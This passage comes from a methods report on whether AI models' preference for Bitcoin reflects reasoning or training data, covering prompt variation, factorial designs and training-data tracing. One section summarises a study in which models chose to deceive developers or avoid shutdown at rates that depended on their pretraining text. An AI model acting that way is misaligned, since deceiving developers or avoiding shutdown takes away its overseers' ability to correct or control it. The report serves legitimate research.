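| High | Low | A fixed slogan | Changes too weak to justify another answer |
| Low | High | The model follows the facts but also reads meaning into the wording | Paraphrases that aren't equivalent |
| Low | Low | No settled preference | A near tie, or answers that depend on the format |

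The researcher needs at least one change to the facts that would persuade almost anyone, to tell a slogan from a firm but reasonable view. For example, the saver might owe the whole sum in tax on Friday, payable only by bank transfer in dollars. A model that still recommends holding Bitcoin until Friday isn't using the facts.

*LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) describes models that were both highly consistent and highly responsive. The models predicted people's survey answers from other answers the same people had given. They were instructed to be a consistent respondent, and rewording that instruction made little difference. When they were told to contradict the earlier answers instead, their agreement with the real people fell below chance. This was an easy test because the change was explicit in the instruction. A model could pass it and still miss a three-month horizon mentioned only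 briefly.

### How far rewording moves an answer

In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026), Kamal, Patwary and colleagues compared questions that have right answers with questions about opinions and values. They tested models from four families (Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen) at temperature 0, changing the questions in seven ways that should not affect the answer. Their score is the share of variants for which a model gave its most common answer, so the example of four Bitcoin answers and one gold answer would score 0.8 instead of 0.6.

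| Change | Questions with right answers | Opinions and values |
|---|---|---|
| Near-synonyms for single words | 0.938 | 0.933 |
| Logically equivalent instruction | 0.943 | 0.928 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.938 | 0.917 |
| Paraphrased instruction | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| Different option labels | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| Different layout | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| Different option order | 0.485 | 0.328 |

Across all the changes, the averages were 0.849 for questions with right answers and 0.787 for opinions. Monetary choices are closer to opinions because they have no right answer. Paraphrasing was much less disruptive than changing how the prompt presented the options, which is a reason to balance the order of the options first.

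The option-order figures need some caution because 0.485 looks very low for questions with a right answer. A model that knows the answer should pick it wherever it appears in the list. A researcher who gets such a result should check that the analysis compares the content of the chosen options, not just their letters.

Kamal and colleagues also found that models differed in which changes affected them, and that the same change affected some question sets more than others. A model may answer consistently when questions are paraphrased but not when their layout changes. It is therefore better to report a separate score for each kind of change than one average for the model.

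Very small changes in wording can change a model's answer. *Measuring the Machine* used 6 to 20 paraphrases of each question from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. Models sometimes answered differently depending on whether "God" had a capital letter, whether "organisation" had an s or a z, and whether the question used a negative. They also preferred "somewhat important" to "moderately important" as an answer. The answer to a question about money could likewise depend on whether the wording is "somewhat safe" or "moderately safe".

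The Bitcoin Policy Institute used one wording for each of its 28 scenarios. Errors from individual wordings will partly cancel out in an average over many scenarios, so they are unlikely to explain a 79.1% share for savings. They could easily affect the result for one scenario, or the comparison between two. *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (2026) shows that equivalent wordings of a prompt produce systematically different answers in simulated surveys, and proposes a statistical test designed to hold across wordings. In a study of money, the simplest precaution is to write each of the two scenarios in several ways and check that answers differ more between the scenarios than between wordings of the same scenario.

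Averaging over many paraphrases gives a steadier number but doesn't show what that number measures, since a model repeating a slogan would also produce a steady average. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) notes that people's answers also shift with framing and question order. It argues that a model's answers should at least stay the same under changes that don't affect the meaning, and that using more prompts doesn't settle whether the model answers from anything like a belief.

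Irrelevant additions to a prompt can also change a model's choice. In *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, Zheng (2026) showed models images unrelated to the payoffs before they chose between a safe asset and a risky one. Pleasant images raised the share of risky choices by 16.8 percentage points. The models' separate estimates of the probability that the risky asset was good hardly changed and stayed close to the correct values. So a model can assess the facts correctly and still choose on some other basis. A study of money can test for this by asking, in separate questions, how likely each instrument is to keep its purchasing power and which one to hold.

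Other leanings seem to persist across prompts. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, found stable attitudes to risk in 50 models, and report that the caution produced by training for harmless, helpful and honest answers persisted when prompts pushed against it. A model this cautious might not shift towards Bitcoin even when the facts favour it, because of a general aversion to risk rather than a slogan about Bitcoin. Researchers can separate these two causes by including cases where the facts favour another volatile asset, such as shares.

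### Whether models revise a view when the evidence turns

In their study of investment analysis, Lee and colleagues tested whether six models would change their judgment of a share. They used 427 companies that had been in the S&P 500 for the previous five years, so that the models would be familiar with them. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, invented arguments for buying and for selling each company's shares, each with a predicted price change of exactly 5%.

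Each model first saw equal numbers of arguments on both sides, ten times in random order. Since the evidence was balanced, any steady lean had to come from the model. The score was the absolute difference between the numbers of buy and sell decisions, divided by ten. Llama 4 Scout scored between 0.75 and 0.96 depending on the industry, and Mistral's 24B model between 0.32 and 0.47. Deciding by coin toss would score about 0.25 on average, because ten tosses usually don't split evenly, so Mistral's lean was fairly weak.

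The team then took the group of shares where a model's leaning was strongest and strengthened the case against that leaning. When the models saw only opposing arguments, they reversed nearly all their decisions. When they also saw some supporting arguments, they reversed far fewer, even though the opposing arguments always outnumbered the supporting ones. A separate test, about whether to buy recent winners or recent losers, used equal numbers of arguments on each side but made the opposing ones predict larger price changes. Even when the opposing arguments predicted a 15% change and the supporting ones 5%, most models reversed fewer than 60% of their decisions. Models with weaker initial leanings generally reversed more.

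One-sided evidence changed almost every answer, so these models weren't just repeating a fixed view. Lee and colleagues interpret the resistance to mixed evidence as confirmation bias, in which a model favours evidence that supports its first view. But simple addition would explain part of the pattern, because three opposing arguments alone leave a net of three against, while adding two supporting arguments reduces the net to one. A better test would compare one opposing argument alone with three opposing and two supporting arguments, since the net is one against in both cases. A model that adds up the evidence should reverse equally often in both, while a model that ignores opposing arguments once it finds support should reverse less often in the second.

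Some resistance may also be sensible, because one of the invented arguments began with "Internal sources suggest", and a careful analyst would discount an anonymous rumour about a well-known company. The paper warns that reasoning models can compare the stated percentages, in which case the test measures arithmetic. For those models, the arguments should differ in relevance or reliability rather than in their percentages.

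The same test works for money. The researcher gives the model balanced arguments for Bitcoin and a Treasury bill, notes which one it favors, and then adds relevant facts for the other one at a time. The added text should contain facts but no verdicts, because models may follow an opinion without weighing it. In *Fin-Bias* (2026), models given long analyst reports agreed with the analysts' ratings significantly more often when the prompt included those ratings. A separate condition can add only a verdict, such as "most company treasurers would choose the Treasury bill". If that sentence changes the answer as much as a relevant fact does, high responsiveness to facts is weaker evidence of reasoning.

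### Wu's eight frames

Wu had the nine models from the experiment with swapped profiles rank the same eight instruments under eight different frames. Six of the frames gave Bitcoin these average ranks, where 1 is the best:

| Frame | Bitcoin's mean rank |
|---|---|
| Autonomous agent | 1.20 |
| Crisis | 1.51 |
| Medium of exchange | 3.57 |
| Reliable money | 5.01 |
| Store of value | 5.38 |
| Reserve asset | 6.11 |

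Changing the frame moved Bitcoin by almost five places, whereas removing its name moved its average rank by only 0.4. A statement that these models "prefer Bitcoin" or "prefer dollars" therefore means little unless it specifies the frame.

A large change between frames can be reasonable. Wu's crisis frame involves capital controls, which can stop people from withdrawing or moving their deposits. Bitcoin should rise in that case, so the model seems to be responding to a fact. The agent frame is harder to interpret. Bitcoin and Ethereum were the only instruments on the list that software could hold without a bank, a broker or a vault. A model that took "autonomous agent" to mean "no bank account" had few other choices, and Bitcoin might well have ranked lower if the list had included a stablecoin.

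The missing stablecoins complicate another comparison. Wu's models ranked Bitcoin higher as a medium of exchange than as a store of value. BPI's study found the reverse, with models choosing Bitcoin in 36.0% of payment answers and 79.1% of savings answers. If we remove the stablecoin answers from BPI's data, Bitcoin has 76.9% of the remaining payment answers and 84.8% of the remaining savings answers. This removes most of the gap, but it assumes that models would have replaced stablecoins with the other instruments in proportion to their shares. Many would probably have chosen bank money because its price is steady.

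The other instruments on Wu's list may explain the rest. Bitcoin's rivals included property, an index fund and gold, which are strong competitors for savings but are rarely used for everyday payments. One of Wu's later tests supports this explanation. Gemma 3 27B compared Bitcoin with seven rivals that included the payment services PayPal and Alipay, and this time Bitcoin did much better as a store of value (average log-odds of −0.10) than as a medium of exchange (−2.29). The test used a single model answering in a different format, so the list may not be the only cause. But it shows that whether Bitcoin does better for saving than for paying can depend as much on the rivals as on Bitcoin.

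### The panel of eleven models

Wu also gave eleven models from eight providers a list in which PayPal and Alipay balances replaced the index fund and the property. Each model ranked the list five times under each of three frames. Bitcoin's average rank across the models was 6.8 as reliable money, 6.3 as a store of value and 3.1 as the best thing to hold for ten years. Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro put it first in all five of their ten-year rankings, and Mistral Large gave it an average rank of 1.2. But when each model chose directly between Bitcoin and a Treasury bill five times, no model ever chose Bitcoin.

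Wu describes the direct question as a forced choice between Bitcoin and the Treasury bill, and the result for Bitcoin was 0 of 5. This seems to conflict with the rankings, since a model that ranks Bitcoin first has placed it above the Treasury bill. Whether the two results do conflict depends on the criterion in the direct question. At least three models contradicted themselves if it asked which to hold for ten years, but not if it asked which was more reliable as money, because those three had ranked Bitcoin between 6.6 and 7.0 of eight on that criterion. Anyone who cites the 0 of 5 as evidence that models reject Bitcoin should also quote the question's criterion.

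The ten-year result has its own weakness. The list contained no shares and no property, which are what many advisers would suggest for ten years. A Treasury bill matures within a year, so the saver would have to keep reinvesting at unknown rates. First place on this list means that the model preferred Bitcoin to gold, Ethereum and several kinds of dollar balance. The five repeats also add little, because Wu ran them at temperature 0. (DeepSeek R1 still varied, ranking Bitcoin anywhere from first to seventh.)

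Presentation can change a model's ranking considerably even when the criterion is the same. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked Bitcoin 2.6 as reliable money in the experiment with listed properties, but 6.6 in this panel. The two new payment services can account for at most two of those four places, so the model must also have ordered the instruments common to both lists differently.

### Finding which part of the prompt does the work

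Wu's frames change several things at once, so they can't show which part of BPI's prompt influenced its result. The most likely parts are the role of an autonomous agent, the list of criteria, and constraints such as minimising "dependence on any single third party, institution, or platform". BPI used the role and criteria with every question and such a constraint with only some, so its data cover just two of the eight possible combinations.

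A factorial design runs all eight combinations of role, criteria and constraint. In versions without the role, the saver is a small company. Versions without the criteria or the constraint leave them out. Both savers should have the same access to a bank account and a digital wallet, so that the role doesn't also change what the saver can use. Each question offers Bitcoin and one ordinary instrument, which the researcher chooses in advance for that scenario. With 10 scenarios, 5 paraphrases and 2 option orders, each combination takes 100 calls per model and the whole design takes 800.

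For each combination, the researcher computes the log-odds of Bitcoin, corrected for position as before. (If all 50 answers in one order are the same, adding half an answer to each count keeps the log-odds finite.) The results for an imaginary model might look like this:

| Role | Criteria | Constraint | Log-odds of Bitcoin | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | −1.5 | 18% |
| Yes | No | No | −0.9 | 29% |
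| No | Yes | No | −1.1 | 25% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 0.3 | 57% |
| No | No | Yes | −0.3 | 43% |
| Yes | No | Yes | 0.3 | 57% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 0.1 | 52% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 1.5 | 82% |

The main effect of a part is the average of the four combinations that include it minus the average of the four that don't. For the role this is 0.3 − (−0.7), or 1.0. The same calculation gives 0.8 for the criteria and 1.2 for the constraint. Every main effect uses all 800 answers, so this design is more efficient than testing each part in a separate experiment.

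An interaction means that the effect of one part depends on another. Here the role raises the log-odds by 0.6 without the criteria and by 1.4 with them, a difference of 0.8. (Many textbooks report half of this difference.) The role may have a larger effect with the criteria because "censorship resistance" sounds more important for an agent that might lose its account than for a company with a bank manager. The constraint adds 1.2 in every case, so it doesn't interact with any other part.

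Changing one part of the prompt at a time would miss how the parts interact. Removing only the criteria from the full prompt would lower the log-odds by 1.2, while adding only the criteria to the bare prompt would raise them by 0.4. Both measurements would be correct, but each would apply only to the prompt it started from.

If a model still prefers Bitcoin when given the bare prompt, without any of the three parts, then none of them fully explains the preference. In the imaginary example, adding all three parts changes a clear preference for the ordinary instrument into a clear preference for Bitcoin, so the preference for Bitcoin comes from the prompt.

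Unlike the role and the criteria, the constraint changes what the saver needs, so a rise in Bitcoin's share is at least partly the right response. The role shouldn't matter much once both savers have the same accounts, and a large effect would suggest that the model associates the word "agent" itself with cryptocurrency. If the criteria matter, a smaller follow-up can drop them one at a time.

The researcher should also compute each effect separately for each scenario. A role effect that appears in nine of ten scenarios is more convincing than an equally large average effect that comes from two. Running a sample of the scenarios in BPI's open-ended format would show whether the same parts matter there.

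### Choosing scenarios, roles and languages

The average result across ten scenarios is informative only if the scenarios represent some larger set of decisions. One way to choose them is to list the facts that vary between real savers (time horizon, size of the sum compared with yearly costs, inflation, access to banks, purpose) and draw combinations at random. This prevents the researcher from writing mostly scenarios that suit one instrument. It also produces some ordinary cases, such as a company saving for next quarter's rent, which a study needs as much as the more interesting ones.

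Wu used a similar grid for a portfolio test on Gemma 3 27B, with 324 investor profiles that varied in risk tolerance, time horizon, inflation, banking access and objective. On average the model put 8.5% of the money in Bitcoin, and the share rose with the investor's risk tolerance. Testing many profiles gives a much better idea of what the model would recommend to different people than asking a single question about an agent's savings.

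User roles need the same care. *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (2026) describes dividing users into types, such as budget-conscious or convenience-seeking, and writing varied prompts that each type might realistically ask. For money, the types might include a pensioner, an exporter, a migrant who sends wages home, a town treasurer and the software agent. The researcher should report results for each type and weight any overall average by how often each type asks such questions. Otherwise the software agent could count for a fifth of the average while asking only a tiny share of the questions.

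Language is harder to vary because it often changes together with the country. A question in Spanish may lead a model to answer for a saver in a country with high inflation, where Bitcoin could be a reasonable choice. To separate the two, the researcher can state the country and ask about a saver in Spain and a saver in Argentina, each in both Spanish and English. Differences between the countries can reflect facts, while differences between the languages for the same country are more likely to reflect what people have written in each language. A second translator should translate each version back into the original language to check that the facts are unchanged.

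### Checking that a paraphrase is one

All of this depends on the paraphrases being equivalent, which is easy to get wrong in finance. "Keep its purchasing power" and "keep it safe" sound alike, but the first is a reason to avoid cash during inflation and the second is a reason to choose insured deposits. In Wu's test of Gemma 3 27B, Bitcoin's average log-odds were −2.29 as a "medium of exchange" and −0.85 as a "payment rail", which made its odds about four times as high as a payment rail. A medium of exchange is the thing people pay with, while a payment rail is the system that carries payments. The model may have responded to that difference in meaning or just to the more technical vocabulary.

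Before writing paraphrases, the researcher should list the facts that define the decision: who is saving, how much, for how long, for what purpose and under what limits. Each paraphrase must contain every fact on the list and no others. Under a rule in *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), survey questions that differ in only two or three words should still differ in only those words after rewording. In a factorial design, the versions of each paraphrase with and without a constraint should therefore be identical apart from the constraint.

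People who don't know the study's purpose should compare pairs of question wordings and judge whether a sensible saver could answer the two differently. Some pairs should differ in a fact, such as three years in one and five in the other. If the readers miss many of those differences, their judgment that other pairs are equivalent is weak evidence. A language model can help write the paraphrases, but preferably not one of the models being tested, since it may introduce wording that suits its own answers.

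Paraphrases can also test whether the model is responding to familiar catchwords. "Store of value" is a standard phrase in arguments for Bitcoin, but the same need can be described as "something that will buy as much in five years as it does now." The researcher can write half the paraphrases with such catchwords and half without. If the model chooses Bitcoin less often in the second half, it was partly responding to the catchwords, and the researcher should score the two halves separately.

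Another check is to reverse the question. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025), which examines how models compare two entities, tests whether accuracy changes when the question asks for the smaller entity instead of the larger. With two monetary instruments, a researcher can ask which one the saver should hold and, in a fresh session, which one the saver should avoid. A model that answers "Bitcoin" to both questions is naming the asset it associates with the topic.

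## Looking for the answer's origin in training

Controlled changes to the prompt show which details affect a model's answer, but not how the model came to answer that way. To prove that an answer repeats training data, a researcher would have to find text in the training corpus that makes the same recommendation, then show that the model would answer differently if it had not been trained on that text.

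Studies of commercial models can't do either, because the developers keep their training data private. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, rank Bitcoin very similarly. Wu suggests shared training as one plausible reason but couldn't test it inside the models, because Anthropic doesn't release their weights. A model's answers alone can't prove what its private training data contains, although Blockworks treats the Bitcoin Policy Institute's result as "definitive evidence" of crypto advocacy in that data.

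Researchers therefore turn to open models. Some methods need only the model's weights, but others also need its training data, which is available for fully open models such as the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus search | A reply and the training corpus | Matching passages and their documents | Whether those passages caused the answer |
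| Checkpoint comparison | Copies of one model saved during training | The stage at which a preference appeared | The origin of a preference that pretraining had already produced |
| Comparison of cut-off dates | Models whose training data end at different times | Knowledge or preferences that change with the date | Whether new opinions or new facts caused the change |
| Influence estimates | An answer, the model and a set of training documents | A ranking of the documents by estimated effect | The effect of documents outside the set |
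| Further training | A model and a chosen body of text | The change in preference that the text produces | Whether the same thing happened in another model |

### Searching for phrases and arguments

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a search tool for OLMo models. The tool finds passages in a model's reply that appear word for word in the model's training data, which for the largest model contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. It keeps the longest and most unusual passages, about 23 for a typical reply of 458 tokens, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. A search takes about 4.5 seconds.

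One reply in BPI's study, quoted in Bitcoinist's *Bitcoin Wins AI ‘Best Money’ Vote*, calls Bitcoin "the hardest money available", meaning that its supply is the hardest to increase. A researcher could put BPI's scenarios to OLMo and use OLMoTrace to search its training data for stock phrases like this one that appear in its replies. But a match wouldn't show that the model had copied its conclusion, because a model that chose Bitcoin by reasoning would probably use the same phrases. OLMoTrace's developers also warn against treating the documents it finds as causes of the reply.

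Failing to find a match also proves little, since small changes in wording can hide a source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that, on computer code with renamed variables, the tool did well on snippets of 7 tokens but ranked the true source much lower than a rival method did once snippets exceeded 15 tokens. People reword arguments about money at least as freely as programmers rename variables.

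Searching for arguments as well as phrases is therefore worthwhile. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) retrieved training examples similar in meaning to a question and had GPT-4o classify the position each one took. The same method could estimate how often documents about saving recommend Bitcoin, gold or bonds, and to whom. The count should include criticism of Bitcoin, because a corpus with many pages praising it may contain even more that call it a bubble.

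### Comparing checkpoints before and after tuning

Bhatia and colleagues also followed four Llama 3 and Qwen3 models through post-training. At regular intervals, each model answered 550 value-related questions five times each, and GPT-4o classified the answers as supporting, neutral or opposing.

Supervised fine-tuning changed the model's answers early in training, and the direction of the change depended on the dataset. When the smallest Llama model was trained on WildChat, which contains real conversations with a chatbot, its share of neutral answers on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. On Alpaca, which contains synthetic instructions, the share of neutral answers rose by only 1 point, while the share of supportive answers rose by 15. Neither dataset was built to teach views on immigration, so a dataset that rarely mentions money could also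 change a model's monetary preferences.

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that preference optimisation then does little to change these values, because the better and worse answers in standard datasets express nearly the same ones. In their results, though, the effect varied by method. On the three topics they tabulate, DPO changed no position by more than 13 points, while SimPO raised support on climate change by 27. Preference optimisation also shifted Parikh's OLMo model towards pesto more than fine-tuning did. A study of monetary preferences should therefore test the model after every training stage.

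The comparison needs a prompt that the model can respond to at every stage of training. An unfinished sentence, such as "For savings she would not need for five years, she chose", works better than a question because both pretrained and tuned models can complete it. A pretrained model may continue a question with more questions instead of answering it.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tuned three pretrained models on survey questions to which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers. They used 11 mixtures of data, ranging from 0% to 100% of one group's answers. On reworded versions of the tuning questions, the models leaned towards the group whose answers made up most of the data, and did so more strongly than the data itself. The lean also spread to questions the data hadn't covered, though less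 strongly.

When the models reasoned before answering, they exaggerated the learned preference less and stayed close to the proportions in the data, but they still had the preference. If monetary preferences work the same way, a model could choose Bitcoin in 79% of savings answers after tuning on data that favoured it by a smaller margin, and the model's stated reasons wouldn't rule this out.

### Memorised data and cut-off dates

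A model's cut-off date is when its training data end. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, used this date to show that GPT-4o had memorised economic data. They asked it for figures by name and date, with no other information. Its average error on the US unemployment rate was 0.03 percentage points for months before its October 2023 cut-off and 0.26 for later months. Its accuracy in placing the rate above or below a threshold fell from 99% to 53%.

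Telling the model to ignore this knowledge didn't work. The researchers instructed GPT-4o to use no information from after 2010, then asked whether economic growth would exceed 2.5% in a given quarter. It was right in 97.6% of quarters before that date and 98.0% of quarters after it, but in only 40% of quarters after its real training cut-off. So telling a model to disregard everything it has read about Bitcoin is not a useful control.

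Lopez-Lira and colleagues also prove that when a model has trained on an outcome, its forecast alone can't show what it would have predicted without that knowledge. A correct forecast could come from skill or memory, and a wrong one could mask a memorised outcome. Tests of memory can show that a model has learned a figure but not that it hasn't, because another prompt might still bring the figure out. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) proposes a statistical test of whether a forecast's apparent accuracy depends on memorisation.

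That test doesn't carry over directly to money, because a preference has no correct outcome to remember. A model can also memorise facts and still reason from them. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) compares this to a student preparing for a game theory exam. If the payoffs change, a good student can solve the new game even though memorised solutions no longer work. Material variations test whether a model can do the same.

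Training cut-off dates could also help trace a preference. Some researchers train series of models on text up to successive dates, without most of the other differences found between commercial generations. If later models in a series favoured Bitcoin more, the growing discussion of it might be the cause. But Bitcoin's price and legal status changed over the same years, so a model that reasoned from facts might shift too. A simpler check uses a monetary instrument launched after a model's cut-off. The training data can't cover that instrument, so the model's answer must depend on the description in the prompt and on what it learned about similar things.

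### Estimating which documents influenced an answer

The direct way to measure a document's influence is to retrain the model without it, which would cost far too much for millions of documents. Influence functions estimate the result instead:

influence of document d on answer a = −∇f(a)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(d)

Here L(d) is the model's prediction error on the document, f(a) is the log-probability of the answer, and ∇ shows how each changes as the model's parameters change. H describes how the total training error curves around the model's current parameters. The formula estimates how giving the document more weight in training would change the parameters, and how that change would affect the answer. An influence of 1 means the document makes the answer about 2.7 times as likely.

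Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used this method to compare recall with reasoning. They ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on two Cohere models' answers to 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematics problems. The answer to a factual question appeared among the 500 most influential documents in 55% of cases for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. The answer to a mathematics problem almost never did, even when it appeared elsewhere in the sample. Documents that influenced the answer to one problem tended to influence answers to others of the same type, and many of the top documents demonstrated a solution method.

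A study of money could look for the same contrast. The researcher would estimate how much each training document influenced the model's answers to two savings questions, one where it chooses Bitcoin and one where it chooses a Treasury bill. If the model works out both answers, many of the same documents should influence both, such as explanations of inflation and liquidity. If it is repeating its training data when it chooses Bitcoin, the most influential documents for that answer should mostly recommend Bitcoin and have little effect on the other answer. The result will be harder to interpret than in mathematics, because a page on how a fixed supply protects savers both teaches a method and promotes an asset.

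The main obstacle is that ranking a whole corpus for a single question takes about as much computation as pretraining the model. Ruis and colleagues so used a sample of 2.5 billion tokens, which may have missed important documents. The estimates also rely on simplifications, such as treating the model's layers as independent. There is some evidence that the estimates work, since removing the most influential documents from a fine-tuning set and retraining lowered accuracy more than removing the same number at random.

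### Training on a chosen body of discourse

Researchers can also change a model's training data and see whether its choices change. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this with writing about AI, comparing four 6.9-billion-parameter models, each pretrained on about 550 billion tokens. In scenarios about AI systems, the models chose between two actions, one of which was misaligned, such as deceiving the developers or avoiding shutdown. The researchers presented the options in both orders.

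| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, scenarios used to write the added documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories and articles about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories and articles about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The added documents made up only about 1% of the training text. Much of the effect remained after the models went through identical post-training. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action in 34% of cases, compared with 9% for the model trained on good examples. However, the model trained on bad examples was less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary text, so post-training can reverse the effect of training text.

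These results show that discourse in the training data can cause a preference, but the experiment used an unusually high concentration of it. Each scenario in the first column had about 2,800 documents favouring one action, and Bitcoin's supporters have probably not covered BPI's scenarios so thoroughly. The team also trained only one model of each type, because each run took about 20,000 hours on an advanced chip.

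BPI's models may have learned from writing about AI agents as well as writing about Bitcoin. BPI told each model that it was an autonomous agent, and many people have predicted that such agents will use cryptocurrency. News reports of BPI's study may add to this effect in future models, which can learn from them that AI agents prefer Bitcoin. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* uses the term "performativity problem" for the general concern that models may behave as theories and findings in their training data say they do.

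The style of the text matters too. *Assert, don't describe* (2026) trained models on small collections of writing about animal welfare and found that moral judgments changed the models' reasoning more than concrete descriptions of the same scenes did. If this holds for money, a thousand posts declaring Bitcoin the best savings may affect a model's answer more than a thousand accounts of people who saved in it. Counting mentions of Bitcoin would miss this difference.

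### Whether stronger models prefer Bitcoin

The Bitcoin Policy Institute argues that more capable models reason their way to Bitcoin. Its evidence is a sequence of four Anthropic models: Claude 3 Haiku chose Bitcoin in 41.3% of answers, Claude 3.5 Haiku in 82.1%, Claude Sonnet 4 in 89.7% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 91.3%. We would expect this pattern if better reasoning led models to choose Bitcoin.

However, more than four fifths of the increase came between the two Haiku models, and the last step, from Sonnet 4 to Opus 4.5, added only 1.6 points. The sequence also leaves out Claude Opus 4.6, which is newer than Opus 4.5 but chose Bitcoin less often, in 76.6% of answers. Other developers' leading models don't fit the pattern either. Grok 4 chose Bitcoin in 50.0% of answers, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in 37.7% and GPT-5.2 in 18.3%, the lowest share of any model in the study. The newer models in BPI's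 follow-up chose Bitcoin for saving somewhat less often, though they came from a different mix of developers.

Even a steady rise in a preference across model generations wouldn't show that reasoning caused it. Developers usually change a model's training data, tuning and size between generations, and any of these could change its preferences. A more capable model may also follow instructions better and so pay closer attention to criteria such as censorship resistance. Knowing more about cryptocurrency doesn't necessarily make a model prefer it. Wu notes that Grok 4.3 leads tests of expertise in the subject, yet it ranked Bitcoin 4.6 out of eight as reliable money and first for an autonomous agent.

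A better test would keep the model the same and change only how much it reasons, which some commercial models let the user set. If reasoning leads the model to choose Bitcoin, the share of Bitcoin answers should rise with the amount of reasoning, at least on neutrally worded questions. A researcher could also compare the answers of all 36 models with an independent measure of capability, separately for each developer.

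### Whether developers agree independently

In BPI's results for saving, models from all six developers favoured Bitcoin. The models all received the same prompt, and their training data probably contain many of the same web pages. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence that they reasoned their way to the best answer than agreement between independent models would be.

Developers may also train on text that other companies' models wrote, which can pass on preferences. Bhatia and colleagues think that models tuned on WildChat became more neutral because the chatbot in those conversations, GPT-3.5, often gave neutral answers. Liu, Xu and colleagues tested this transfer more directly. They had models with known political, educational or religious leanings answer 5,000 questions from each of three sets covering common sense, general knowledge and school mathematics, then trained smaller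 models on the answers. The smaller models picked up their teachers' leanings in every combination tested, even when the two models came from different families. No one has shown that a preference for Bitcoin has spread this way, but the possibility weakens any argument that relies on agreement between models.

Across all four roles of money, the developers agreed much less:

| Developer | Average share of Bitcoin answers |
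|---|---|
| Anthropic | 68.0% |
| DeepSeek | 51.7% |
| Google | 43.0% |
| xAI | 39.2% |
| MiniMax | 34.9% |
| OpenAI | 25.9% |

BPI takes the gap between Anthropic's and OpenAI's models as a sign that training data and alignment methods shape the answers. That is plausible, but we can't tell from the gap which of the two matters more. BPI also says this gap is wider than any gap between types of scenario, but in its own figures the developers differ by 42 points, while Bitcoin's share differs by 48 points between saving and settlement.

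These differences show that capable models don't all reach the same conclusion from BPI's prompt. The models could still be reasoning, since they can weigh the same facts differently.

### An experiment to separate the corpus from post-training

A fully open model such as OLMo would allow a direct test. The researcher makes three copies of the pretrained model and continues pretraining each on 1 billion tokens, half from the original corpus and half new. The new text argues for Bitcoin in one copy and for government bonds in another. In the third, the control, it argues in the same style about something unrelated, such as cooking. Tice and colleagues used the same amount of text in one version of their experiment, and much of the effect remained after post-training.

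Each copy then goes through post-training twice, once with the standard data and once without any examples about money or investment. The researcher tests every copy before and after post-training on savings questions that don't appear in the new text, using mirrored options. The log-odds of choosing Bitcoin over a Treasury bill might look like this:

| New text | Before post-training | After standard post-training | After post-training without money examples |
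|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated (control) | −0.8 | −0.2 | −0.7 |
| For Bitcoin | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| For government bonds | −1.8 | −0.9 | −1.5 |

In these invented results, arguments for Bitcoin raise the log-odds by 1.4 compared with the control, and 0.9 of that remains after standard post-training. Post-training raises the control's log-odds by 0.6, but by only 0.1 when the money examples are removed, so most of its effect comes from those examples. A researcher without the control arm would see the Bitcoin copy rise from 0.6 to 0.7 and might conclude that post-training had almost no effect.

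All three new texts should include the same basic facts about Bitcoin and bonds, so that the copies differ in the opinions they were trained on rather than in the facts. The researcher should also repeat the experiment with several random seeds, which is practical because the added training is less than 1% of the original pretraining.

Researchers could train a fourth copy on arguments for scarce assets that never mention Bitcoin. If it then chose Bitcoin more often, the training would have changed how much weight it gives to scarcity rather than what it associates with Bitcoin's name. Swapping the instruments' profiles could confirm this, because the copy should then favour whichever instrument has the fixed supply.

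This design tests whether added discourse can create a preference, but not whether ordinary web text already did. To test that, a researcher would have to filter the original corpus and pretrain a new model. The filter should remove recommendations about Bitcoin but keep plain descriptions, so that the model still learns facts about it. The result would apply to OLMo, and only the developers of commercial models could run the same test on their own corpora.

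## What the model's explanations and internal activity can show

Most researchers can't retrain a model, but they can read the reasons it gives and, if it is open-weight, inspect its internal activity as it answers. In the Bitcoin Policy Institute's study, models choosing Bitcoin for savings consistently cited its fixed supply, self-custody and independence from institutions, which are also the standard public arguments for it. Counting how often each reason appears therefore can't show whether a model reasoned its way to Bitcoin or repeated arguments from its training data.

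In all seven of BPI's savings scenarios, the model is told to give its choice before its explanation. A model writes one token at a time, so if it follows that order, the written explanation comes too late to affect the choice. It may still correctly describe what led to the choice. Researchers call such an explanation faithful, and there are several ways to check whether one is.

### Making the stated reason false

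If a model says it chose Bitcoin for its fixed supply, the researcher can ask again in a fresh session with a scenario where the supply isn't fixed. *Position* (2026) describes a test of this kind, which changes the factors the model called decisive in its reasoning and checks whether the model then behaves as that reasoning implied.

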